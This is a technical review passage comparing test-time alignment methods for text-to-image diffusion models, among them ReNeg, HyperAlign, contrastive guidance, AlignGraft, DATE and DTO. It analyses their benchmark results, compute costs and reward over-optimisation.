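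TRS beats best-of-N by a modest margin. Its ImageReward score is 0.18 higher, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer its image about 54% of the time. The search takes nearly four minutes.

#### Does this contradict Flash-BoN?

The two papers' results on running time are consistent. TRS scores each picture once, as best-of-N does, and takes only 9% longer, so it avoids the overhead that hurt the guided searches in the Flash-BoN test. DTS* had the same problem as those searches: it beat best-of-N with a similar number of model calls but took more than four times as long, enough time for best-of-N to draw nearly 1,800 pictures instead of 400. FK steering used six times as many scores as best-of-N, but barely beat it on ImageReward and was slightly below it on HPSv2.

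The papers report conflicting results for zero-order search, the closest relative of TRS. It beat best-of-N in the tests by Schweiger and colleagues but lost to it in those by Rawal and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. The tests used different image models, budgets and search settings, and any of these differences could matter. For example, Schweiger and colleagues tried 20 neighbours at a time, while Ma and colleagues tried only two.

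Schweiger and colleagues also evaluate images with the same score that their search maximised, whereas Rawal and colleagues used a separate judge. When Rawal and colleagues used ImageReward both to select and to score the images, the score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 with the first few candidates and then barely changed. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", the image with the highest score contained a banana. Schweiger and colleagues show similar failures, in which TRS found images with high rewards that missed the intent of the prompt.

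TRS therefore raises a chosen score more than best-of-N does in nearly the same time. Flash-BoN's gains hold up with a separate judge, but TRS's image tests did not include one, and neither method's image tests include human ratings. In principle, the two methods could be combined by having TRS search with drafts that take less compute than full pictures, provided the drafts rank the noises in roughly the same order as full pictures would.

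## Training a small addition to a frozen model: ReNeg and HyperAlign

TRS and the other search methods start again for every new prompt. A developer can instead do this work once, in advance, by training a small addition to the image model, such as a negative embedding or a network that proposes adjustments. Each picture then takes little more time to generate than usual.

These methods resemble fine-tuning on a smaller scale, because the developer has to train the addition before using it and retrain it if the reward changes. None of them is therefore strictly training-free, even though the image model stays frozen. Several of the papers use labels such as "test-time alignment" and "plug-and-play", which describe how the addition works once it has been trained.

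### ReNeg: a negative prompt without words

A negative prompt reaches the image model only as an embedding. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 that is 77 vectors of 768 numbers, or 59,136 numbers in all, and most possible values don't correspond to any text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ReNeg*, use gradients to search this space for one negative embedding that works with every prompt:

1. Start from the embedding of the empty prompt.
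2. Take a training prompt and denoise with guidance, using the current negative embedding, until a random point in the last third of 30 steps.
3. Estimate the finished picture in one jump and score it with HPSv2.1.
4. Backpropagate through that jump only and update the embedding. Everything else stays fixed.

Training has to include guidance because the negative embedding affects the output only through guidance. At the scale of 7.5 used here, guidance multiplies any change in the negative prediction by −6.5, so the embedding has a lot of influence on the result despite its small size.

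Li and colleagues give a different argument for why so few parameters are enough. They measured how strongly the output responds to each set of parameters and got a value about 340 times as high for the negative embedding as for the full model. But their formula divides by the number of parameters, while the quantity being divided grows only with the square root of that number. Even if every parameter had the same effect, the embedding would score about 120 times as high because it has fewer parameters.

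Training used 10,000 prompts from the ImageReward data and no new human labels. It ran for 4,000 updates of 64 prompts each, or 256,000 partial generations. Tang and colleagues measured two seconds per 50-step picture for this model. At that speed, running the partial generations one at a time would take about 70 GPU-hours, and batching should reduce that.

The table gives results for the PartiPrompts collection. The handwritten negative prompt combines terms that users commonly recommend.

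| Negative input | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 25.67 | 18.40 | 5.23 |
| Handwritten list | 26.79 | 19.14 | 5.26 |
| ReNeg, one embedding for all prompts | 29.16 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| ReNeg, adjusted to each prompt | 29.84 | 19.97 | 5.50 |

ReNeg is clearly better than a handwritten list, but the score it was trained to raise exaggerates the difference. ReNeg's gain over the empty prompt is three times the handwritten list's on that score, but only twice on PickScore. DNP, an earlier training-free method that gets a negative prompt by captioning a deliberately bad picture, reached a PickScore of 19.81 in the same test.

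When Li and colleagues used the learned embedding as an ordinary prompt, it produced pictures with muted colours and no clear subject. Guidance steers generation away from such pictures, so it probably makes colours more vivid. People like vivid colours up to a point, but increasing vividness is also a familiar form of reward hacking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guided pictures sometimes depart from the prompt.

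The version adjusted to each prompt starts from the shared embedding and makes up to ten more updates, stopping after three rounds without improvement. The published algorithm doesn't guarantee a better result than the shared embedding, although Li and colleagues say it does. It draws new noise in every round, so a higher reward may be due to chance, and it returns the latest embedding rather than the best one. The average gain is small and requires up to ten extra generations.

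A negative embedding can be reused with any model that has the same text encoder. On ControlNet, which adds control over pose and layout, ReNeg raised HPSv2.1 from 26.83 to 30.79 and the aesthetic score from 5.54 to 5.95. PickScore hardly changed (19.49 to 19.52), and the handwritten list did slightly better on it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReNeg's pictures scored higher on HPSv2.1 than those from the handwritten list 93% of the time. Li and colleagues also report that aesthetic quality improved on two video models, by a lot for ZeroScope (49.9 to 58.7) and very slightly for VideoCrafter2 (58.0 to 58.6).

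### Noise hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network whose output configures another network. In 2025, Eyring and colleagues, who had developed ReNO, proposed noise hypernetworks, which output a good starting noise for the image model. ReNO runs a new search for each picture, whereas a noise hypernetwork is trained in advance on many prompts and noises and then outputs the improved noise directly. The image model's weights don't change, and every picture is still one the model would generate from some starting noise.

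As in DNO, the gradient has to travel back through every denoising step to reach the noise. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) say in *HyperAlign* that this is why noise hypernetworks are trained on distilled one-step models. When they tried to train one on the full multi-step Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training needed too much memory and the pictures had structural artefacts.

They also compared noise hypernetworks with their own method on one-step models, training both in one-step mode. These are the ImageReward scores when the same models then drew with one, four or 16 steps:

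| Image model | Method | 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | Alone | 0.559 | 0.457 | 0.164 |
| | Noise hypernetwork | 0.873 | 0.776 | 0.255 |
| | HyperAlign | 1.326 | 1.132 | 0.616 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Alone | 1.097 | 1.059 | 0.849 |
| | Noise hypernetwork | 1.166 | 1.127 | 0.852 |
| | HyperAlign | 1.333 | 1.147 | 0.906 |

The noise hypernetwork improved SD-Turbo a lot but FLUX.1-schnell only a little, and most of its benefit disappeared by 16 steps. HyperAlign scored higher throughout, although its own developers ran the comparison. On one-step SD-Turbo, both methods lowered CLIP similarity, from 0.269 to 0.255 with the noise hypernetwork and to 0.260 with HyperAlign.

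A noise hypernetwork runs once per picture, before sampling. The added computation is negligible over 50 sampling steps, but with a one-step generator, a noise network as large as the image model would double the total.

### HyperAlign: new adapter weights for each picture

HyperAlign adjusts the denoising itself. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 10,240 numbers, compared with 1.6 million in the matrix itself. Ordinary LoRA training produces one adapter for all prompts. HyperAlign trains a hypernetwork that produces a different one for each picture:

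1. Feed the hypernetwork the current latent, the step number and the prompt's embedding.
2. It outputs 1,024 numbers for each of 128 attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 192 in FLUX.1-dev. Fixed matrices, learned in training, expand these into full adapters.
3. Add the adapters to the image model's weights and take the next denoising step.

HyperAlign-S repeats this at every step, HyperAlign-P at three chosen points early in the process, and HyperAlign-I only at the start.

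Training maximises the HPSv2 score of the estimated finished picture. A second loss makes the adapted model predict the noise in pictures that people preferred, which keeps it close to real preferences. In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with the reward alone gave an HPSv2 score of 0.313, but CLIP similarity fell to 0.250 from the original model's 0.275. With both losses, HPSv2 was 0.296 and CLIP similarity rose to 0.285.

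Training took 8 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12 for FLUX.1-dev. The tests used 1,000 prompts from *Pick-a-Pic*:

| Image model | Method | Seconds per picture | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Alone | 3 | 0.250 | 20.66 | 0.111 | 0.275 |
| | HyperAlign-I | 3 | 0.288 | 21.94 | 0.595 | 0.287 |
| | HyperAlign-S | 5 | 0.296 | 22.01 | 0.773 | 0.285 |
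| FLUX.1-dev | Alone | 15 | 0.307 | 22.26 | 1.023 | 0.265 |
| | Best of 20 | 300 | 0.311 | 22.26 | 1.124 | 0.267 |
| | HyperAlign-I | 16 | 0.353 | 22.18 | 1.242 | 0.251 |
| | HyperAlign-S | 20 | 0.361 | 22.37 | 1.251 | 0.260 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, every score improved. By the Bradley–Terry rule, HyperAlign-S's ImageReward gain means people would prefer its picture about 66% of the time. On FLUX the figure is 56%, PickScore barely moved and CLIP similarity fell, so a large part of the rise in HPSv2 may not reflect any difference people would notice. The comparisons with search methods also need some caution, because DAS scored below the unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every measure, including the reward it was meant to raise, which suggests that its settings were poor.

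Adding CLIPScore to the training reward improved faithfulness. With both rewards, FLUX's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.70, mostly from better colour scores. Its position score did not improve (0.21 to 0.20), as expected from rewards that carry little information about where objects belong.

In a study with 100 participants and 100 prompts, HyperAlign on FLUX got more votes than four other alignment methods on overall preference, visual appeal and match to the prompt. It also reduced variety less than DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, which fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning. The average difference between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.538 to 0.497 with HyperAlign, 0.466 with DanceGRPO and 0.390 with MixGRPO.

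#### Is the image model still frozen?

HyperAlign is a form of fine-tuning that varies with the input, under the usual definition, which counts added trained weights as fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues describe the image model as frozen, and its stored weights stay the same, but it generates images with different weights, part of which came from training.

A noise hypernetwork can only produce images that the original model could already generate, and ReNeg changes only an input that the model already accepts. HyperAlign can produce images that the original model would not generate from any noise, so it relies more on its second loss to prevent reward hacking. It also needs full access to the weights, so it cannot be used with closed systems.

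### Guidance from a model of disliked images

Guidance combines two predictions and pushes the picture away from the negative one. Most fine-tuned systems use the same network for both, so training it toward attractive pictures also makes the negative prediction more attractive. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model trained to draw pictures people dislike to make the negative prediction.

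Wang and colleagues need no new data. Diffusion-DPO, a common fine-tuning method, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, so they swap the two pictures in each pair and run the same program. When training with a reward model, they replace the reward r with 1 − r.

The negative model, which is trained on disliked images, can't differ too much from the other model. If their predictions were independent noise with a variance of 1, guidance at scale w would produce a variance of w² + (w − 1)², or 98.5 at w = 7.5. Wang and colleagues therefore set the negative model's weights to θ + αη + βδ, where θ is the original model, η is the change learned from liked pictures, δ is the change learned from disliked ones, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. Including some of η keeps the two models' predictions similar enough to subtract.

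On plain SDXL, NPO raised ImageReward from 0.625 to 0.683. Its gain on top of a DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 is less clear. ImageReward rises from 0.11 to 0.31 in the main results, but the appendix lists the DPO-tuned model at 0.26, which leaves a gain of only 0.05. The appendix also compares NPO with longer DPO training. NPO scored higher on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, but seven times as much DPO training gave a higher ImageReward (0.40 against 0.31).

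Fifteen volunteers cast 750 votes and generally favoured NPO for fine detail, colour and lighting, and to some extent for composition. They were not asked how well the images matched the prompt.

### Contrastive preference guidance

Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, treat human preference as if it were a prompt. Their simpler method, PGD, pushes from the original model's prediction toward a DPO-tuned model's and past it. The contrastive version, cPGD, trains one copy of the model on liked pictures and another on disliked pictures, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and uses

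e = e_base + w(e_liked − e_disliked)

Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the original model predicts 0.30, the liked model 0.42 and the other fine-tuned copy 0.37. Both copies have moved up by a similar amount, perhaps because all the training pictures share a style. Subtracting one copy's prediction from the other's cancels that shared shift and leaves a difference of 0.05. At w = 2 the result is 0.40, whereas pushing toward the liked model alone would give 0.54.

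Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on 424 prompts. The figures are the share of prompts on which each method's picture scored higher than plain SDXL's:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO (fine-tuning) | 71.7% | 65.8% | 61.6% | 53.3% |
| Diffusion-NPO | 58.7% | 53.5% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| PGD | 78.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% | 51.9% |
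| cPGD | 80.0% | 69.8% | 64.9% | 50.9% |

PGD and cPGD beat the fine-tuned model on every score except the aesthetic one, which they hardly changed. Diffusion-NPO made the pictures less faithful, as measured by CLIP similarity. It did better when added to DPO, raising the average win rate across two prompt sets from 65.2% to 70.0%. All these scores are automatic, and PickScore was trained on the same kind of data as the models.

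The trained pair also works with other versions of SDXL. Adding cPGD to a version already fine-tuned with another method, SPO, raised the average win rate against plain SDXL from 76.9% to 82.2%. Quality peaks at a guidance weight around 6, and stronger guidance makes pictures less natural.

#### Reusing models that already exist

In *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) build such pairs from models that others have released. A model that only draws in an unwanted style is easy to find and can serve as the disliked half. Their method, CGG, takes the differences from several pairs, weights each one separately, and adds them to one base prediction.

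With five pairs at equal weight, CGG was the only method tested that beat SDXL on all five scores: PickScore, ImageReward, safety, realism and a preference for red. Fine-tuning for safety raised the safety score from 0.958 to 0.990 but cut realism from 3.50 to 0.23, because the pictures drifted toward anime.

CGG can also replace a text negative prompt. Lu and colleagues asked for scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and tried to suppress that style. A negative prompt tended to turn the drawings into photographs. Guiding the images away from a Ghibli-style model removed the same amount of the style but kept them as drawings.

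### Steering a large model with a small one's tuning

A fine-tuned model and its original can together replace a reward model. If fine-tuning reaches the reward-tilted distribution exactly, the fine-tuned model's probability for a picture divided by the original's is exp(r/β)/Z. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, show that the same ratio for partly denoised latents is E[exp(r/β) | x_t]/Z. The gradient of this ratio's logarithm is the look-ahead term that is hard to estimate in most steering methods. Here it can be computed with two forward passes and no backpropagation.

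Their method, AlignGraft, takes this signal from a small pair and applies it to a larger model that nobody has tuned for the reward:

v = v_large + w(v_small,tuned − v_small)

Here v is the predicted velocity. If tuning changes nothing, the large model's output stays the same. The models must share a latent space, text encoders and a way of adding noise.

The main experiment steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters) using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion) and a copy of Medium tuned by reinforcement learning.

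| GenEval | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Medium, tuned on GenEval | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Large | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Large with AlignGraft | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The transfer works well, especially for position, which the preference-based rewards hardly improve. But the small tuned model still scores higher on its own and takes less computation, so AlignGraft makes sense only if the large model's pictures are better in other ways. GenEval was also the tuning reward, and its scorer is not very reliable for recent models. With a pair tuned on PickScore, however, the steered large model beat the small tuned one on the held-out score HPSv2.1 (0.336 against 0.332).

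Stronger guidance eventually leads to reward hacking. With the PickScore pair, colours became gaudy. With the GenEval pair, a plain white background replaced the scenery. Most scores peaked at moderate strength and then fell.

Xie and colleagues call the transfer exact, but it is exact only for each step taken separately. The look-ahead term averages over pictures that the small model would finish, not the large one. There is also a problem that Lu and colleagues describe for their own method: guidance combines the distributions of noisy pictures, whereas an exact sampler would combine the clean distributions and then add noise, which gives a different result.

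### What each method trains, stores and runs

| Method | Trained in advance | Extra storage | Extra work per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeg, shared embedding | 59,136 numbers | About 0.1 MB | None if guidance is already on |
| Noise hypernetwork | A network that outputs noise | That network | One pass before sampling |
| HyperAlign | 80 million parameters for SD 1.5, 200 million for FLUX | A hypernetwork of 0.4 or 0.6 billion parameters | Up to 2 seconds for SD 1.5, 1 to 5 for FLUX |
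| Diffusion-NPO | A model of disliked images | One or two sets of weight changes | No extra predictions |
| cPGD | Models of liked and disliked images | Two sets of weight changes | Two more predictions per step |
| CGG | Nothing, if suitable models exist | Up to two models per preference | Up to two more predictions per step for each preference |
| AlignGraft | A small model's tuning, unless already public | The small model and its tuned version | Two small-model predictions per step |

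These additions can be large relative to the image model. HyperAlign's hypernetwork for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is nearly half the size of the image model, mostly because it reuses part of that model to process the latent. AlignGraft runs 13 billion parameters per step instead of 8 billion, so it should take about 60% longer. In a test with two FLUX models of equal size, the computation would triple.

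The number of pictures needed to recover the training time depends on the alternative. HyperAlign trains for 8 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In that time, FreeDoM, a gradient-based steering method that takes two minutes per picture, could make about 240 pictures. Best-of-4 takes about 12 seconds per picture, against 5 for HyperAlign-S, so it would take about 4,100 pictures to recover the training time.

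More training can remove the extra predictions in cPGD. Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to imitate the combined output, and it won more often than the other fine-tuned models they compared it with. Each picture then takes the normal time to generate, but the image model is no longer frozen.

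## Optimising the sampling path: DTO and a test of five methods

ReNeg, HyperAlign and the other additions must be trained before use. DATE and DTO need no training and act between the starting noise and the finished picture. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) explains that acting at this stage could help because methods such as ReNO, which change only the starting noise, cannot correct the path once generation has begun.

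### DATE: a text embedding that changes during sampling

An image model normally receives the same text embedding at every step. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that the best embedding depends on how far the picture has developed, so their method, DATE, adjusts it along the way. To do this, it estimates the finished picture from a partly denoised latent in one jump:

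x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e) / √ᾱ_t

Here e is the noise prediction, and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the noise disappears. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, a latent entry of 0.9 with a predicted noise of 0.5 gives (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.75.

An update has four steps:

1. Run the network with the current embedding c and estimate the finished picture.
2. Score the estimate with a reward such as CLIPScore or ImageReward.
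3. Backpropagate through the scorer and that one network call to get the gradient g with respect to the embedding. Replace c with c + ρg/‖g‖, which moves it a fixed distance ρ, normally 0.5.
4. Run the network again with the new embedding and take an ordinary denoising step.

To save time, DATE usually updates the embedding at only 5 of 50 steps and keeps it unchanged in between. Each update starts from the previous one, so the embedding can move further than ρ from the original. Na and colleagues add a penalty to limit this drift.

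They prove that the best embeddings within the allowed distance score at least as well as the original. This result is weak because the original is one of the allowed choices. It also applies to the exact optimum, whereas DATE takes a single approximate step toward it. They also prove that, for small ρ, changing the embedding has nearly the same effect as adding a guidance term to the latent. That term moves the latent toward places where the change of embedding that most increases the reward would also make the latent more probable under the model.

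#### What DATE gained

Na and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from photo captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives the standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better.

| Method | Minutes for 64 pictures | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embedding, 50 steps | 5.6 | 0.320 | 0.213 | 18.7 |
| Fixed embedding, 70 steps | 7.9 | 0.320 | 0.214 | 18.3 |
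| DATE, 5 updates for CLIPScore | 7.8 | 0.324 | 0.236 | 17.9 |
| DATE, 5 updates for ImageReward | 7.8 | 0.322 | 0.479 | 18.6 |
| DATE, 50 updates for ImageReward | 24.2 | 0.322 | 1.297 | 18.2 |

Five updates improve the picture more than 20 extra denoising steps do in the same time. With ImageReward as the target, the gain implies that people would prefer the new picture about 57% of the time. Fifty updates raise ImageReward about four times as much as five do, but CLIPScore is no higher than after five, so the extra gain may be partly reward hacking. In those 24 minutes, the model could also have generated four ordinary pictures for each prompt.

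Gains in faithfulness vary with the prompt. On prompts for two animals, 50 updates to optimise CLIPScore raised the TIFA score from 0.685 to 0.816, but on prompts for two coloured objects they raised it only from 0.640 to 0.664. Backpropagation raised memory use from 24 to 61.5 GB for the same batch, though lower numerical precision reduced this to 33 GB.

*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, which shares three researchers with the DATE paper, retested DATE in October 2026 with ImageReward as the target. On GenEval, an independent test of faithfulness to the prompt, DATE averaged 0.438 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.426 for the model alone and 0.453 for generating five pictures and discarding the worst. The simpler method was also faster, taking 8.8 seconds for four pictures while DATE took 32.9. DATE scored higher on ImageReward (0.364 against 0.180).

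The retest also introduces a method that changes the sampling path, but without gradients. It denoises four latents together, scores the picture estimated from each, and moves the other three latents toward the best-scoring one. The four pictures averaged 0.511 on GenEval and took 8.1 seconds. The benefit is less consistent for users who want only the best of the four. On SDXL with 50 steps, that picture scored 0.606 on GenEval, slightly below the 0.613 of ordinary best-of-4.

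#### Adjusting the empty prompt instead

The guidance formula also uses the embedding of the empty prompt, which a program can adjust during sampling too. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, call their version Null-TTA. At each of 100 steps, it updates the empty-prompt embedding several times, with a penalty for changing the noise prediction too much. It then draws three candidates for the next latent and keeps the one with the best estimated picture.

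The Null-TTA paper argues that optimising embeddings is less open to reward hacking than optimising noise, because directions in the embedding space correspond to meaningful changes in the picture. Its results support this. With PickScore as the target, the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.339 to 0.946 with Null-TTA, 0.871 with DAS and 0.396 with DNO. In a blind study with 16 people and 800 evaluations, Null-TTA came first 42% of the time, DNO 31% and DAS 27%. Null-TTA is slow, though faster than DNO. It took 8 minutes 40 seconds to match the HPSv2 score that DNO reached in 19 minutes 38 seconds.

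### DTO: treating the noise predictions as free variables

DATE and Null-TTA send gradients through the image model. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DTO, a method that avoids this. A deterministic sampler computes each latent from the previous one and the network's noise prediction. A program can store those predictions and adjust them directly as ordinary numbers, without computing gradients through the network.

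*SONIC* (2025), a method for filling in missing parts of images, had already used a similar shortcut. It treats everything the network adds to the starting noise as a constant, so the gradient passes directly from the finished latent to the noise. DTO also makes the network's predictions adjustable.

The algorithm is as follows:

1. Generate a picture normally. Store the starting noise x_T and the guided predictions e_T, …, e_1, and score the picture.
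2. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the noise and every stored prediction, using only the reward model, the decoder and the sampler's arithmetic. Move them all a small distance along it.
3. Run the sampler again from the new starting noise. At each step, ask the network for a fresh prediction e′ and use the blend ê = e′ + w_t(e − e′), where e is the adjusted prediction.
4. Score the new picture. Store the blended predictions and repeat from step 2, for ten rounds in all.
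5. Return the highest-scoring picture from any round, including the original.

Step 3 pulls the path back toward what the model would have predicted by itself. Its strength depends on the weight

w_t = 1 − t/T for t ≥ T/2, and w_t = 1 for t < T/2

where t counts down from T. With 50 steps, the weight is 0 at the start, so the sampler uses the network's own prediction. It rises to 0.2 at t = 40 and 0.5 at t = 25, then jumps to 1. From there on the adjusted predictions go through unchanged, so there is no pull-back in the second half of sampling.

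#### A two-step example

Suppose a latent has one entry, the sampler takes two steps, and each step is x_{t−1} = x_t − 0.5e_t. The starting noise is 1.0 and the predictions are 0.8 and 0.6, so the latent goes from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.3. Suppose also that the reward rises by 2 for each unit added to the final value.

The gradient is then 2 for the starting noise and −1 for each prediction. With a step size of 0.1, the noise becomes 1.2 and the predictions become 0.7 and 0.5. Without the pull-back, these values give 1.2 − 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.6.

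With the pull-back, the sampler runs the network again. The weight is 0 at the first step, so if the network predicts 0.9, the latent becomes 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75. The next weight is 0.5. If the network now predicts 0.7, blending that with the adjusted value of 0.5 gives 0.6. The final value is then 0.45, so the pull-back has cancelled half of the change.

The pull-back also makes DTO more than a way of editing the finished latent. With common samplers, the finished latent is a weighted sum of the starting noise and the predictions, so every gradient is the same array multiplied by a different constant. Without the pull-back, the update only adds a multiple of that array to the result. In the example, it added 0.3, which a direct edit of the final value could also have done. The image model influences the new picture only when the network makes new predictions from the changed latent.

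Like HyperAlign, DTO can produce an image that the frozen model would not generate from any starting noise, so it depends more than ReNO does on its protection against reward hacking.

#### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that after one round

R(new) ≥ R(old) + η‖∇R‖² − L Σ_t (1 − w_t)‖e′_t − e_t‖ + O(η²)

where η is the step size and ∇R is the gradient over the whole path. L is the most the reward can change per unit of movement along the path. The term with η‖∇R‖² is the expected gain from the gradient step, and the sum measures how far the pull-back moves the predictions.

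L can't be smaller than the length of the gradient. For small steps, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if the total pull-back is shorter than the gradient step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not useful when the predictions have drifted far or the gradient is small, and that it does not prove the pictures stay realistic. Step 5 of the algorithm gives a simpler guarantee that the returned picture never scores below the original. Both guarantees apply to the reward model's score, not to what people prefer.

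### Five methods on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared DTO with best-of-10, DNO, ReNeg and DATE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 400 prompts from the HPSv2 test set. HPSv2 was the reward, and its scores here are multiplied by 100. The times are for one H100 GPU. Two annotators rated 50 pictures per method from 1 to 5, judging visual quality and match to the prompt together.

| Method | HPSv2 (target) | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | Seconds per picture | Human rating |
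|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 | 1.3 | 3.00 |
| Best of 10 | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 | 6.3 | 3.31 |
| Best of 20 | 28.14 | 21.45 | 30.23 | 78.01 | 0.643 | about 17 | – |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 | 427 | 3.33 |
| ReNeg | 29.07 | 21.11 | 26.64 | 66.68 | 0.173 | – | 3.35 |
| DATE | 29.19 | 21.38 | 28.47 | 72.54 | 0.339 | 16.6 | 3.36 |
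| DTO | 40.75 | 23.41 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 16.7 | 3.60 |

DTO has the best score in every column except time. However, the methods optimised HPSv2, which is also Zhang and colleagues' main measure. DTO gained more than four times as much as best-of-10 on HPSv2, but only 1.25 times as much on ImageReward, which it did not optimise.

Best-of-20 is the fairest comparison because it takes about as long as DTO. DTO leads it by 0.059 in ImageReward, which means people would prefer DTO's picture about 51% of the time, and by 1.2 points in VQAScore. DTO's lead is clearer in PickScore, but that metric probably shares some of HPSv2's biases.

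#### How much the human ratings can tell

With two annotators and 50 pictures, each average comes from 100 ratings. DTO's lead of 0.24 over DATE is 24 rating points in total. The other four methods are within 5 points of each other, too close to rank. If ratings vary by about one point from picture to picture, two equally good methods would typically differ by around 0.2 by chance. Using the same prompts for every method should reduce this chance difference somewhat.

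The ratings are good evidence that DTO improves on the unsteered model, which it outscores by 0.60, and weaker evidence that it beats the other methods. The two annotators agreed well, but that doesn't make up for the small number of pictures. In a second, blind study on Stable Diffusion 3, again with 50 pictures per method, the model alone scored 4.04, best-of-10 4.14 and DTO 4.26.

#### Were the other methods at their best?

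ReNeg was probably at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used its ready-made negative embedding because the code for adjusting it to each prompt was not public. They also ran it at a guidance scale of 5, but Li and colleagues trained it at 7.5. Since the effect of a negative embedding grows with the scale, the embedding had only about 60% of its intended strength. Zhang and colleagues did not time ReNeg, but a ready-made embedding adds no computation, so it should take about 1.3 seconds. Its human rating is similar to those of methods that take 5 to 300 times as long.

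Zhang and colleagues describe DTO as about ten times faster than DNO, but their measurements, 427 seconds for DNO and 16.7 for DTO, make it about 25 times faster. DNO's time depends heavily on its settings. Zhang and colleagues used 50 denoising steps, whereas Tang and colleagues found that DNO can reach high rewards within a minute with only 15. DTO generates 11 pictures, the original and one in each of ten rounds. At 1.34 seconds each, these would take 14.7 seconds, so the gradients add little to its time.

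DTO needed 11 GB of memory, less than DATE (12 GB), DNO (18 GB) and best-of-10 (20 GB). Best-of-10 generated all its candidates at the same time. Generating them one after another would use less memory but take about 13 seconds.

The comparison does not include a prompt rewriter, DAS or Flash-BoN. The lack of a rewriter matters because a single rewrite by a language model takes little computation and considerably improved VQAScore in the tests of PRIS.

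#### Other image models and more prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models and repeated the test for three models on the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench. All these results use HPSv2 as the reward.

| Image model | Prompts | HPSv2, best of 10 | HPSv2, DTO | VQAScore, best of 10 | VQAScore, DTO | ImageReward, best of 10 | ImageReward, DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,600 | 28.17 | 39.20 | 66.85 | 67.61 | 0.610 | 0.617 |
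| SDXL | 400 | 30.90 | 43.01 | 84.33 | 84.63 | 1.155 | 1.220 |
| SDXL | 1,600 | 30.24 | 40.57 | 73.98 | 73.64 | 1.066 | 1.071 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 400 | 32.07 | 43.78 | 84.96 | 85.36 | 1.269 | 1.289 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1,600 | 31.19 | 41.95 | 77.03 | 76.69 | 1.260 | 1.267 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 400 | 32.75 | 41.02 | 81.77 | 83.09 | 1.252 | 1.279 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 4 steps | 400 | 32.34 | 45.86 | 84.31 | 84.74 | 1.293 | 1.372 |

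DTO raises HPSv2 by 8 to 14 points more than best-of-10 (drawing ten pictures and keeping the best) on every model, so the optimiser works well on new architectures and even with four steps. It has little or no advantage on the held-out scores. On the 1,600 prompts, DTO's lead in ImageReward is never more than 0.007, and best-of-10 has the higher VQAScore on two of the three models. On these two scores, best-of-10 does as well as DTO, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it takes less than half the time.

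The human ratings somewhat favour DTO, so it may make the images look better in ways that ImageReward does not measure. There is little evidence that DTO makes images more faithful to the prompt than best-of-10 when both use HPSv2.

### Which parts of DTO matter

Zhang and colleagues tested several reduced versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same 400 prompts:

| Version | HPSv2 (target) | VQAScore | ImageReward |
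|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.48 | 70.36 | 0.015 |
| Full DTO | 40.75 | 79.20 | 0.702 |
| No pull-back | 44.49 | 71.42 | −0.038 |
| Direct edit of the finished latent | 34.06 | 74.20 | 0.255 |
| Starting noise only | 37.49 | 76.90 | 0.508 |
| First half of the path only | 36.65 | 76.72 | 0.473 |
| Second half of the path only | 24.25 | 71.74 | 0.077 |

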